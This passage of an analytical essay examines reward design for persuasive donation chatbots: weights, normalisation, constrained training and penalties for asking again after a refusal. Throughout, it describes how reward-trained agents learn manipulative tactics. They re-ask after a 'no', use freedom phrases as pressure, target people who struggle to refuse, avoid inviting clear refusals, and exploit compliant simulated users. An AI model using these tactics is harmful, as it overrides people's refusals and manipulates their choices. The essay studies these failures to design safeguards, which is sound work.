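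An agent that asks for 50 cents after a persuadee has refused to give $1 does something similar, except that a door-in-the-face asker expects the first refusal and relies on it. An agent rewarded for donations could learn to do this too, by opening with a sum that few people would give so that it can ask for less later. Its second request would even count as more polite in Brown and Levinson's sense, because it imposes less.

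The door-in-the-face technique seems to increase agreement more than action. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) combined 35 years of research and found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and people saying yes. The correlation with what people actually did was only 0.052 and not statistically significant. If about half of people comply, these correlations mean gains of roughly 13 and 5 percentage points. The technique also worked better for requests to volunteer or take part in research than for others, such as requests for money.

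Rewarding an agent for promises made in the chat would therefore encourage it to ask again after a refusal more strongly than rewarding it for money actually given would.

Askers can also combine the two techniques. *Door-in-the-Face and But-You-Are-Free* reports two experiments on donations to non-profit organisations, with 120 and 1,292 people. Some people heard a larger request first, some heard that they were free to refuse, some heard both, and some received a direct request. The techniques produced higher compliance than the direct request.

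In a chat, the combination might read: "Of course, you're completely free to say no. Would 50 cents be possible?" The agent acknowledges the person's right to refuse, but the person has just refused and the agent is asking again.

### Warmth in a donation chatbot

Many human and artificial persuaders open with "How are you?", and some evidence suggests that showing an interest in people makes them more willing to help. Guéguen and Pascual cite a 1990 study by Howard in which people were more likely to comply with a request if they were first asked how they felt.

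In a larger experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, randomly assigned 790 people to one of eight versions of a chatbot that asked for donations to Save the Children. The chatbot appeared either as "Jessie" or as "Jessie (bot)". It began with personal questions such as "Do you have kids?", with questions about the charity and past donations, with both, or with neither. As in PersuasionForGood, people entered their final donation privately.

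The experiment did not vary how polite or empathetic the replies were, but the agent's personal opening questions were somewhat like a show of interest. One participant believed the agent, Jessie, was human because it "seemed very warm and interested in my life". Across all versions, 45% of people gave something. The questions did not raise donations overall, and the versions without them did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

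After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot's warmth. Among those who had believed the label they saw, people who rated it warmer were more likely to donate, but the correlation was only 0.17, so warmth ratings accounted for about 3% of the variation in who donated. The correlation doesn't show that warmth caused the donations, because people who had decided to give may have felt better about the conversation afterwards.

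Ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.15 with donating, which was not statistically significant. This is further reason to doubt the persuasiveness ratings for the two 2022 systems, since a person can find an agent persuasive and still give nothing.

About a third of participants believed they were talking to a human, whether or not the name included "(bot)". These people donated more often, and personal questions worked better on them than on people who thought they were talking to a bot. They were also more likely to donate a different amount from what they had promised in the chat. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may promise more to another human to save face, and that this pressure may disappear when they think they are talking to a machine. However, the researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so people who thought Jessie was human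 may have differed in other ways.

The chatbot worked through a fixed series of appeals until the person agreed or the appeals ran out. When someone agreed, it asked whether they would consider giving more. In a sample conversation, a user offers $1 and doubles it after this question. Another participant decided that Jessie was a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". The researchers thought the program might have misclassified what such users wrote, but it would not have stopped at the first refusal even if it had classified their messages correctly.

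Jessie's replies came from templates and from messages written by human persuaders, and were sometimes incoherent. A current language model can adapt its sympathy to what a person has just said, so the weak relationship between warmth and donations in this study may not apply to it.

### What an agent could learn from donations alone

Suppose that adding "It's entirely up to you" to a request raises the share of people who donate from 40% to 50%. If an agent receives 1 point for each donation, requests with the phrase earn 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 without it. Reinforcement learning will then tend to make the phrase more common, even though the reward has no term for courtesy or choice.

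If the developer adds a soft term worth 0.1 points whenever the agent mentions the person's freedom, requests with the phrase earn 0.6 points and the others still earn 0.4. Training favours the phrase with or without the soft term, so someone reading the agent's messages can't tell whether the term made any difference.

The two rewards favour opposite behaviour only if the phrase stating a right to refuse reduces donations. If it lowers the share of donors from 40% to 35%, an agent trained on donations alone will tend to drop it. If the reward also includes the soft term, which adds 0.10 points for using the phrase, requests with the phrase earn an average of 0.45 points and requests without it earn 0.40, so the agent will tend to keep it.

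| Effect of the phrase on donors | Points with and without it, donations only | Points with and without it, soft term added |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 40% to 50% | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Stays at 40% | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| Falls from 40% to 35% | 0.35 and 0.40 | 0.45 and 0.40 |

The middle row may be the most realistic, given the seven low-risk studies. In that case, the donation reward gives the agent no reason to add or remove the phrase, but the agent may still use it because the model learned to write politely before it was trained to persuade. A courteous phrase may therefore come from the soft term, the donation reward or the model's earlier training, and only the soft term reflects the developer's decision to reward courtesy for its own sake.

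Likewise, an agent may come to say "I'm sorry money is tight" more often because the sympathy keeps people in the conversation long enough for a second request. Neither phrase is evidence that the agent will accept a refusal.

### Telling information from pressure

Pascual and Guéguen seem to have noticed the tension in their technique early on, since they ended the title of a 2002 article with "the paradox of a manipulating freedom". A *Correction* (2019) to that article appeared later.

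A good reply to this suspicion is that some people may not know they can refuse. The researchers who ran the conversation in the donation task also paid the participants, some of whom may have worried that refusing would affect their pay. Telling them they are free to refuse gives them information they need to consent. If more of them then donate, this doesn't prove that anyone manipulated them, because they may be more willing to consider a request when they don't feel pressured. A donation is also better evidence of consent when the donor knows they can refuse.

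Both accounts can predict more donations, so counting donations won't show which is right. Researchers could instead ask people privately, before the conversation, whether they want to give and whether they know they may refuse, then randomly assign them to receive the request with or without the sentence.

| Measurement | If the sentence mainly informs | If it mainly adds pressure |
|---|---|---|
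| Donations from people who said beforehand that they did not want to give | fall or stay the same | rise |
| Effect on people who already knew that they could refuse | little or none | similar to the effect on others |
| Gap between the amount promised and the amount given | shrinks or stays the same | grows |

None of these results would be conclusive alone. A reluctant person might change their mind for good reasons, such as learning what the charity does, so both groups would have to receive the same facts. There is already a hint for the second row. Experimenters have found that the word "liberty" on the asker's T-shirt can also increase compliance, even though nobody learns from it that they may refuse. But given the doubts about the whole technique, this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

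Asking people for their reasons would probably help less. *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?* compared charity requests that used the freedom sentence, a statement about what other people do, or both. In one study, when asked why they had agreed or refused, people gave much the same answers whichever wording they had heard.

The scale for threats to freedom has a different weakness. If the sentence works by reducing reactance, people will report less pressure whether or not the persuader means to accept a refusal. People also feel reactance only if they believe they are free to choose. Someone who thinks the donation is compulsory may therefore not feel or report any threat, even though their agreement would not be free.

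The agent's response to a refusal may be a better test of whether the persuadee is free to refuse than any of these measures. If she replies "Then I'd rather not" and the agent thanks her and stops, it was accurate to tell her she could refuse. If the agent asks for 50 cents instead, she can still refuse, but she has to do it again each time the agent asks.

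## How the weights are chosen

The weights in a reward set how much each term counts relative to the others. If a donation earns 1 point and a courteous reply earns 0.1, training treats ten courteous replies as worth one donation. The developers of the two 2022 systems chose their weights by how well the trained models predicted text, rather than by deciding how many donations the charity should give up for courtesy.

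### Weights chosen by perplexity

Samad and colleagues gave a weight of 0.55 to emotion, 0.25 to persuasion strategy, and 0.1 each to consistency and repetition. Mishra and colleagues spread the weight more evenly, as the table below shows. Both teams tried several combinations and compared the perplexity of the resulting models on a tenth of the data held back for this purpose.

Perplexity depends on the probability that a model gives to each word that actually comes next. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model with a perplexity of 11 is about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among 11 equally likely ones, so lower is better. These are some of the combinations that the two teams tried:

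| System | Persuasion | Emotion | Politeness | Other two terms | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samad and colleagues (chosen) | 0.25 | 0.55 | not used | 0.1 each | 11.25 |
| Samad and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.1 | not used | 0.1 each | 11.26 |
| Samad and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.4 | not used | 0.1 each | 11.27 |
| Samad and colleagues | 0 | 0 | not used | 0.6 and 0.4 | 11.32 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 each | 11.0662 |
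| Mishra and colleagues (chosen) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 each | 11.0671 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 each | 11.0785 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 each | 11.3123 |

The perplexities Samad and colleagues list range from 11.25 to 11.32. The model gave the actual next word a geometric average probability of 8.89% with the best weights and 8.83% with the worst. Their second-best combination put 0.7 on persuasion strategy and only 0.1 on emotion, nearly reversing the priorities of the chosen one, yet its perplexity was only 0.01 higher. Neither team mentions training any combination more than once, and a different random seed could easily change the perplexity by more than 0.01.

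Mishra and colleagues chose the combination of weights with the second-lowest perplexity, 0.0009 above the lowest. They write that they took the one with the "highest perplexity", presumably meaning the best. The combination with the lowest perplexity had more weight on politeness (0.3) and less on persuasion strategy (0.2). All nine combinations that used every term scored between 11.066 and 11.081, so there was almost no reason to prefer one of them to another based on perplexity.

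Larger differences in perplexity would not have helped much either. The researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities the model assigns to messages that other people wrote. The model writes no replies in this test, so perplexity doesn't measure how people would respond to it or whether they would donate. A model scores better when it predicts what the human persuader wrote, even if the persuader was curt or asked again after a refusal.

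Both papers list a perplexity of 12.45 for the model before reinforcement learning. In the system by Samad and colleagues, training lowered this to 11.32 with the worst weights and 11.25 with the best. If the figures are comparable, about 94% of the improvement came regardless of the weights. This fits the suspicion that the agents learned mainly by imitating the gold response, which earned 10 points whatever the weights were.

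Samad and colleagues would have needed people to talk to agents trained with different weights to find out how the weights affect donations or courtesy. They tried ten distinct combinations, so testing each with 50 people would have required 500 conversations, and each donation rate would still have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Effective weights

The printed weights also misstate the priorities, because the terms do not use the same scale. The label-match score for strategy, emotion and politeness runs from −2 to +1, a range of 3 points. The word-overlap scores for coherence and repetition run from 0 to 1. Multiplying each weight by the range of its term gives the most that the term can change the reward. For the weights of Mishra and colleagues, this gives:

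| Term | Weight | Range | Weight × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion strategy | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Emotion | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Politeness strategy | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Coherence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Repetition | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the researchers trained with the working version of the formula and not the misprinted one, the printed ratio of 3:3:2:1:1 is effectively 9:9:6:1:1. In Samad and colleagues' system, the ratio of emotion to persuasion to consistency to repetition changes from 5.5:2.5:1:1 to 16.5:7.5:1:1.

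The penalty factor β also acts as a weight. The label-match score, p − β(1 − p), runs from −β to 1, so its range is 1 + β. Raising β from 2 to 3 would make the terms that use this score a third more influential, even with the listed weights unchanged.

The range is only an upper limit on a term's influence, because training depends on how much the term differs between the replies being compared. Suppose one candidate reply has a METEOR score of 0.35 and the other 0.15, and the emotion classifier gives the gold label a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With the weights of Mishra and colleagues, the METEOR gap contributes 0.02 points and the emotion gap 0.54, 27 times as much. If both candidates also use the same politeness strategy and the politeness classifier is equally sure of both, the politeness term cancels out and has no effect at that turn, despite its weight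 of 0.2.

The "persuasion" term compares strategy labels, so a weight of 0.3 on it and 0.2 on politeness sets the relative importance of two kinds of resemblance to a human persuader. None of these weights sets a trade-off between politeness and money.

### PROBE-RPO

Liu and colleagues varied a weight and measured its effect on the persuasion outcome with simulated persuadees. Their method, PROBE-RPO, is named after the three yes-or-no questions, or probes, that they put to the persuadee on every turn.

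After each reply from the simulated persuadee, a program copies the conversation for each of the three questions, adds the question to the copy and reads the probabilities that the persuadee's language model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. It then discards the copy, so the questions never enter the actual conversation. For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes", which gives a number between −1 and +1. The average of the three numbers is the persuadee's "belief", and the reward for a turn is half the change in belief since the previous turn.

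Over a whole conversation, these changes add up to half the difference between the last belief and the first. An agent therefore can't earn more by dragging the conversation out. The full reward has three parts:

R = r(decision) + r(strategy) + λ · (sum of the turn rewards)

The decision score, described earlier, runs from −3 for rejection to +3 for full acceptance. A language-model judge gives the strategy score, which runs from −2 to +2. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the probes count.

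λ is not quite a weight on a soft term. Only the probe about understanding the persuadee's worries resembles empathy, while the other two concern persuasiveness and openness to the proposal. The three runs with different values of λ still show how hard it is to choose a weight sensibly.

Full acceptance ends the conversation at once, while a conditional acceptance gives the agent two more exchanges to turn it into a full one. The researchers trained one agent for each value of λ and tested several saved versions of each on the same 120 scenarios. These are the results for the best version from each run:

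| λ | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 28.3% | 7.5% |

The acceptance rates have a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. This doesn't include variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one run per value. Liu and colleagues also seem to have picked the best version of each agent by its results on the same 120 scenarios, which would inflate the results for all three.

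The agent with the most acceptances also had the most rejections, 11 conversations compared with 5 for λ = 0. However, an earlier version of the λ = 0 agent had 18 rejections, and most of these disappeared within 20 more training steps, so the difference between 5 and 11 may have little to do with λ. The rejection rate also leaves out refusals that the agent overcame, because only the third rejection ends a conversation. If the persuadee rejects the proposal twice and then accepts it, the conversation counts as an acceptance.

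The researchers' explanation for the peak in the middle seems plausible. At λ = 0, all four conversations in a training group earned the same reward in 21% of groups, so the agent learned nothing from them. At λ = 0.5 this happened in 10% of groups, and the probes could still separate the conversations in most of those.

At λ = 1 the probes had too much weight, because they barely distinguish full acceptance from conditional acceptance. In the λ = 0.5 run, the average reward from the probes was 0.479 for conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 for those that ended in conditional acceptance. The researchers also labelled 5,108 of the agents' messages and found that the two goals favour different behaviour. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and by when, were associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance but had the worst effect on the reward from the probes.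 Open questions about the persuadee's concerns had the best effect on that reward and no clear link with acceptance.

Liu and colleagues warn that a developer cannot choose λ from the training results. The agent with λ = 1 looked best during training, where its acceptance rate peaked at 58.3%, compared with 52.1% for λ = 0.5. On the test scenarios, it was the worst of the three agents. Between its 60th and 80th training steps, its acceptance rate rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% in testing.

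Testing on new scenarios solves that problem, but not the more basic one of choosing a soft term's weight by the number of acceptances. Liu and colleagues preferred λ = 0.5 because it produced the most acceptances. If a developer chose the weight of a refusal term this way, the term would get a weight of zero whenever respecting refusals reduced acceptances, which is when it is needed.

### Giving the persuadee a choice

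Liu and colleagues also counted how often agents explicitly left the choice to the persuadee or said there was no pressure. The untrained model relied more on these phrases than the trained agent did and offered far fewer concrete plans. It won full acceptance in 5.0% of scenarios and reached no decision in 65.8%. The researchers link this indecision to its style. The trained agent still used the phrases throughout the conversation, but they were secondary.

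Neither the decision reward nor the probes directly reward offering a choice, so the trained agent had reason to keep phrases that offer one only where they helped with something else. In one test scenario, a laboratory manager has to persuade a senior scientist to have a result replicated before publication. The simulated scientist resists pressure, however good the arguments are. The agent proposes a concrete 30-day plan, then hands the decision back with "we'll own it, you set the terms", and the scientist accepts on the next turn. The phrase may well have been sincere in the sense that the scientist could have refused. But it also helped the agent earn reward, and the published comparison doesn't show how the agent uses such phrases after someone has declined.

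A probe question, such as whether the persuadee feels pressured, could measure pressure directly. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues give a version of their formula in which such a question would count negatively, so the agent earns points when the pressure falls. They mention this only as a possible safeguard and used no such probe in their experiments.

Suppose a developer adds a fourth probe that measures how pressured the persuadee feels, and keeps λ at 0.5. If the persuadee goes from feeling no pressure to feeling a great deal, the probe's score rises from −1 to +1. The belief then falls by 2/4 and the reward for the turn by half of that, which is a loss of 0.125 points after multiplying by λ. Turning an undecided persuadee (−1) into one who accepts (+3) adds 4 points. An agent that can get acceptance by applying pressure would therefore still do so, unless the developer gave the pressure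 probe a much larger weight of its own.

### Several rewards under GRPO

A weight's influence also depends on how the algorithm scales the rewards. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues divided the outcome part of the reward by the standard deviation but not the part from the probes. As a result, the probes had about three times as much influence as their raw scores suggest, and they made up 15.6% of the training signal at λ = 0.5 and 27.1% at λ = 1.

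Most developers add all the rewards together first and normalise the sum. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what this does to the weights. The effective weight of a term is

weight × (spread of the term) / (spread of the sum),

where both spreads are standard deviations within the group. A term that varies a lot drowns out a term that varies little, whatever the printed weights. The alternative is to normalise each term separately and then apply the weights.

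The choice can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose a group contains four conversations in which the persuadee says no at some point. In the first, the agent asks again and wins full acceptance. In the other three, it respects the refusal; two of these end without a decision and one ends in rejection. A refusal term gives 1 point for respecting the "no", and both terms have a weight of 1.

| Conversation | Decision | Refusal term | Sum first, then normalise | Normalise separately, then add |
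|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, accepted | 3 | 0 | 1.54 | −0.13 |
| Respects the refusal, no decision | −1 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| Respects the refusal, no decision | −1 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| Respects the refusal, rejected | −3 | 1 | −1.26 | −0.57 |

With the same weights, training makes the agent more likely to ask again if the developer adds the rewards before normalising them, and less likely if the developer normalises each one separately.

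*MO-GRPO* (2025) found that plain GRPO may improve one objective at the expense of the others, so it rescales each reward by its variance to make them all contribute evenly. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group, then rescales the total across the whole training batch. It does this because plain GRPO can give a reply the same normalised score whether it satisfies one goal or two. If one reply in a pair scores 0 and the other scores 1 or 2, the normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71 either way. Normalising each reward separately changes these values to −1.41 and 1.41 when the better reply satisfies both goals.

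*BalCapRL* (2026) proves the general point that normalising a sum discards information about how each reply traded one reward against another. Normalising each reward separately recovers some of this information but doesn't resolve direct conflicts between rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three replies that each score 1 point in total, two from one reward and the third from the other, and write that their method would still find differences between them. But the two rewards are exact opposites here, so with equal weights their normalised values also cancel out. If two replies win a donation by pressing and the third respects the refusal and wins none, the agent learns nothing from the comparison until someone gives one goal more weight.

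Even a deliberate change of weight may have little effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and within a length limit. Staying within the limit was the easier goal. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Courtesy is probably also an easy goal, since a model can add "please" and "I understand" to almost any message. If so, halving the weight on courtesy might not change the wording.

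The remedy was to give the easier reward only if the model had also achieved the harder one. With this change, the weights had a steadier effect and accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. For a persuasive agent, respecting a refusal may be the goal that should come first, in which case the agent would be rewarded for a donation only if it had not asked again after a "no".

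Making one reward depend on another can also worsen performance. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues tested a reward that dropped to zero whenever the car broke any of several safety rules. Training with this reward lowered the model's overall score. The researchers blame the all-or-nothing reward, from which the model learns little when it breaks one rule but does everything else well.

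### What a weighted sum can reach

Even a developer who has adjusted for the reward terms' different scales and can set their effective weights exactly cannot produce some behaviours by choosing weights. A trade-off curve, which economists call a Pareto front, shows why. To draw one, a developer measures every available policy on two goals, keeps those that no other policy beats on both, and joins them. The curve shows how much of one goal an agent has to give up to gain more of the other.

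In a hypothetical example, 100 people have just declined to donate, and the agent can follow one of three policies: accept the refusal, ask each person once more, or ask each person twice more.

| Policy | Further requests | People who end up donating |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 5 |
| Ask everyone once more | 100 | 14 |
| Ask everyone twice more | 200 | 27 |

Each donation adds 1 point, and each further request subtracts k points. If k is 0.10, accepting the refusal earns 5 points, asking once earns 4 and asking twice earns 7, so asking twice is best. If k is 0.12, they earn 5, 2 and 3, so accepting the refusal is best. At k = 0.11, accepting the refusal and asking twice tie at 5 points, and asking once earns 3. No value of k makes asking once the best policy, so a developer who raises k gradually will see the best policy switch directly from asking twice to accepting the refusal.

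The middle policy loses because the second of the two extra requests brings in more donations than the first. If asking once had brought in 18 donors instead of 14, it would have been the best policy for any k between 0.09 and 0.13. A weighted sum can select only points where the curve bulges outwards, and the middle policy lies in a dent.

In theory, a developer can get an intermediate result by mixing the two extremes. An agent that asks half of the people twice more and doesn't ask the other half again makes 100 further requests and gets 16 donations on average. Asking everyone once more takes the same number of requests but gets 14 donations.

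The two policies affect people very differently, though. When the agent asks everyone once more, each person has to refuse again. The mixture gives 50 people two more requests and the other 50 none, so nobody gets the average of one. A trained agent would also be unlikely to choose the 50 at random, because the reward favours asking those most likely to give in, who may include people who find it hard to say no.

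### Limits in place of weights

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can choose a limit, for example that the agent may ask again after at most 5% of refusals. In constrained training, the agent maximises its reward subject to this limit, and the algorithm finds the weight. In symbols, R is the reward, C is a cost that counts violations, d is the limit and E stands for the average over conversations:

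maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The usual method turns this back into a weighted sum by subtracting μ · (C − d) from the reward. The number μ, a Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that changes during training. While the agent breaks the limit, μ rises, and when the agent stays below the limit, μ falls, though never below zero. A simple rule adds the excess over the limit to μ after every batch of conversations. With a limit of 5%, the numbers might develop like this:

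| Batch | Refusals after which the agent asks again | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.66 |

The developer does not have to guess that the penalty for a repeated request should be about two thirds of the reward for a donation. The final multiplier also shows roughly how much reward the agent would gain per unit if the limit were loosened slightly.

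*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, applied this idea to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from people's preferences between replies. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, and used PPO with a multiplier to increase helpfulness while limiting harm. They wanted to avoid a fixed ratio between the two goals, which may overemphasise one as the model changes. The equivalent for a persuasive agent would be to have people judge persuasiveness and pressure separately.

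In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers for rewards that combine several components. They were concerned about overoptimisation, in which a component's score keeps rising after the text has stopped improving. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method. Researchers find the score beyond which a higher reward no longer means better text, then train the model to reach that score while staying close to its original behaviour. This method seems well suited to empathy scores, since a little sympathy may help but a lot soon sounds false.

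Girgis and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO, normalising each term separately. In their driving tests, they required the car to comply with each of several safety rules in 99% of cases. In one set of test scenes, the constrained agent stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best agent with fixed weights. The constrained agent's overall score was 0.774, compared with 0.623 for the other agent. It also made slower progress along the route, as one would expect from a more cautious agent.

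Neither agent reached 99%, so including a limit in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the same objection to *Safe RLHF*, which offers no formal guarantee, and proposes a statistical test to provide one. These results come from driving, mathematics and general-purpose assistants, and nobody seems to have tried training a persuasive agent with a limit on repeated requests.

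A limit on an average has the same weakness as a mixture. If the agent may make one further request per refusal on average, the best policy in the earlier example is to press half the people twice and leave the others alone, because this produces 16 donations instead of 14. A developer who wants to protect each person has to apply the limit to each conversation separately. The limit covers only the refusals that the refusal detector recognises.

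### Who should set the weights

Designers who use one of these methods to calculate the weights are still making a judgment about how much each reward matters. If they choose an algorithm that makes every reward contribute evenly, they are treating courtesy and acceptance as equally important. Girgis and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Li and colleagues that involves the same kind of judgment. It scores replies for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and gives each a weight of 1. Equal weights may be a reasonable starting point, but they need a justification as much as any others do.

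In practice, the developers choose the weights. They do not receive the requests themselves, and they may be working for a charity that wants donations. Any harm from a high weight on persuasion falls on the persuadees, but none of the methods described here involves asking them about the weights. In *Safe RLHF*, human raters influence what counts as harmful, but the researchers choose how much harm to allow.

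Developers could consult persuadees without much difficulty by asking about limits instead of weights. Many people could answer the question "After you have said no, how often may the agent ask again?", but few could say whether a politeness term should have a weight of 0.2 or 0.3. A developer who prefers weights could at least publish what they imply, so that a charity's trustees or donors can object. In the example with three policies, a penalty of 0.11 means that the agent may make about nine unwanted requests for each additional donation.

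People will differ on how much pressure they accept, so weights based on an average of their answers would expose some of them to more than they accept. It may become possible to adjust the trade-off for each person. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a method that balances reward and cost while the model writes its reply, without changing the trained model. With a similar method, a persuadee could ask for an agent that takes the first "no" as final. The charity could just as easily weaken that protection after a review, so it would matter who controls the setting.

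A developer who thinks donors should decide for themselves whether to give, even to a cause they believe deserves more money, does not need to calculate exactly how much harm a repeated request does. The penalty only has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by making one. A charity might object that the children it helps have interests too, and that their need for food or medicine matters more than a few unwanted requests. Weights that included these benefits in full would nearly always favour asking again. But the same argument would justify misleading people or making it difficult to leave the conversation, and most donors would presumably reject it in those cases.

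## Rewards and rules for stopping after a refusal

The penalty needed to make an agent stop asking after a refusal depends on how much the agent can gain by asking again. The decision scores that Liu and colleagues used allow a rough estimate.

### What an agent gains by asking again

Suppose a woman has just declined to donate. The agent can close the conversation, which then counts as a rejection and scores −3, or it can ask once more. If it asks, she accepts with probability p (+3), becomes undecided with probability q (−1) or refuses again (−3). The expected score for asking is

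3p − q − 3(1 − p − q) = 6p + 2q − 3.

Asking therefore earns 6p + 2q more points than closing. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.2, the difference is 0.7 points, so closing is the better choice only if the penalty for asking again is larger than 0.7. If a refusal detector catches only a fraction d of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 0.7/d, which is about 0.88 when d is 0.8.

Only the three scores come from Liu and colleagues. The probabilities are hypothetical, and the calculation ignores conditional acceptance, the judge's strategy score and the probes. It also allows the agent only one more request, whereas in the training environment a conversation ends on the third rejection, so the agent can ask twice more after the first. If both attempts have the same chances, and the conversation ends once she accepts or becomes undecided, two attempts gain 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.7, or about 1.2 points. A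 penalty applied once per conversation would then have to exceed 1.2, but a penalty for every repeated request would still only have to exceed 0.7.

More than half of the 0.7-point gain from asking again comes from people who move from "no" to "undecided", which brings the charity nothing. If refusal and indecision both scored −1, asking again would gain only 4p, or 0.2 points. A developer could also give −1 to a conversation that the agent closes after a refusal, and keep −3 for one where the persuadee has to refuse again. Closing would then earn −1 and asking again −2.3, so this 2-point bonus for stopping would reverse the incentive.

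The simulated persuadee's instructions may give the agent another reason to keep persuading after a refusal. The persuadee is instructed to end the conversation undecided if the persuader keeps repeating itself or applying pressure without adding anything new. It checks for this before it checks whether the proposal conflicts with its values. If such an ending scores −1, like other undecided conversations, an agent that faces a firm refusal can gain 2 points by continuing until the persuadee ends the conversation this way. The judge's strategy score may offset this gain, since it can lower the reward for a conversation by up to 2 points.

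### Simulated persuadees who give in

An agent rewarded only for the money it raises has a reason to keep asking after a refusal, because ending the conversation there earns $0 and another request cannot earn less. Hong and colleagues used donation size as the reward in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. They used one language model to replace the persuader's weak messages in finished PersuasionForGood conversations with more promising ones, and another to write how each conversation might have continued. They then trained the agent on the old and new versions together.

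In one sample conversation, a user says they have no interest in helping. The agent replies that it understands their "hesitation" and that every dollar makes a difference. When the user calls donations a waste of money, the agent admits that some charities spend badly but keeps defending Save the Children. Two competing agents, which used GPT-3.5 with written instructions and no such training, tell sceptical users that they understand and begin to invite them to reconsider another time. Hong and colleagues criticise these prompted agents for conceding too early.

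With real people, conceding seems to have reduced donations only a little. The trained agent raised an average of $0.57, compared with $0.51 and $0.42 for the two agents that conceded. Only 15 people took part, and the amounts varied so much that the trained agent's lead over the better of those two could easily be due to chance. With users played by GPT-3.5, the trained agent raised $0.85 and the others $0.40 and $0.35. The benefit of persistence was far clearer in simulation, but the simulated group included more unfriendly and sceptical users, which makes the two results harder to compare.

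Another system shows how agreeable a simulated persuadee can be. *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent persuaded 91% of simulated persuadees to donate, in an average of 3.3 turns. In PersuasionForGood, 54% of real persuadees gave something. The simulated persuadee's instructions say that someone is trying to persuade it to donate and tell it to reply in one short sentence, but give it no budget and no reason to refuse.

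Training against persuadees like these could teach an agent to press harder than real people's behaviour would justify. Suppose the chance of acceptance after a refusal is 5% with people but 30% in simulation, and q stays at 0.2. The gain from asking again is then 0.7 points with people and 2.2 in simulation. A penalty of 1 would outweigh the gain with people but not the gain in simulation, where the agent learns.

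### Four ways to make an agent stop

A developer can subtract points for each further request, add points for closing politely, cap the rate of further requests, or use a stopping rule. To compare these options, suppose 100 people have declined. Ninety are settled and would accept a second request 2% of the time, while the other ten are persuadable and would accept it 32% of the time. In both groups, 20% would become undecided. The average chance of acceptance is still 5%, as before, but asking again now gains 0.52 points with a settled person and 2.32 with a persuadable one.

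Suppose also that the agent can tell the two groups apart and can ask each person only once more. The refusal detector recognises 80% of refusals in each group, and the agent cannot predict which ones the detector will miss.

| Design | People asked again | Persuadable people asked again, out of 10 | Expected donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive to stop | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Penalty of 1 point for asking again | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
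| Bonus of 1 point for closing at the first refusal | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Average cap: ask again after at most 10% of refusals | 12.5 | 10 | 3.25 |
| Stopping rule | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The penalty lowers the agent's reward by 0.8 points on average, since the detector misses a fifth of refusals. This protects the settled people, but the agent still asks all ten persuadable ones because asking them gains 2.32 points on average before the penalty. The penalty therefore fails to deter the agent where asking gains the most. It would have to exceed 2.9 to protect these ten, and 7.5 to deter the agent from asking someone who is certain to give in, because moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 6 points and the detector catches only 80% of refusals.

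An agent can avoid large penalties for continuing after a refusal by making it harder for people to refuse clearly. For example, it could ask "Which of these children's stories stays with you most?", which doesn't invite a "no", and put off asking "Would you like to donate?" until it expects a "yes".

A bonus for closing politely has the same effect as a penalty of equal size in this example, provided that the agent loses it by asking again. If the agent can ask again, hear another refusal and still collect the bonus by closing politely then, asking costs it much less. For a bonus b and a perfect detector, the gain from asking becomes

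6p + 2q − b(p + q).

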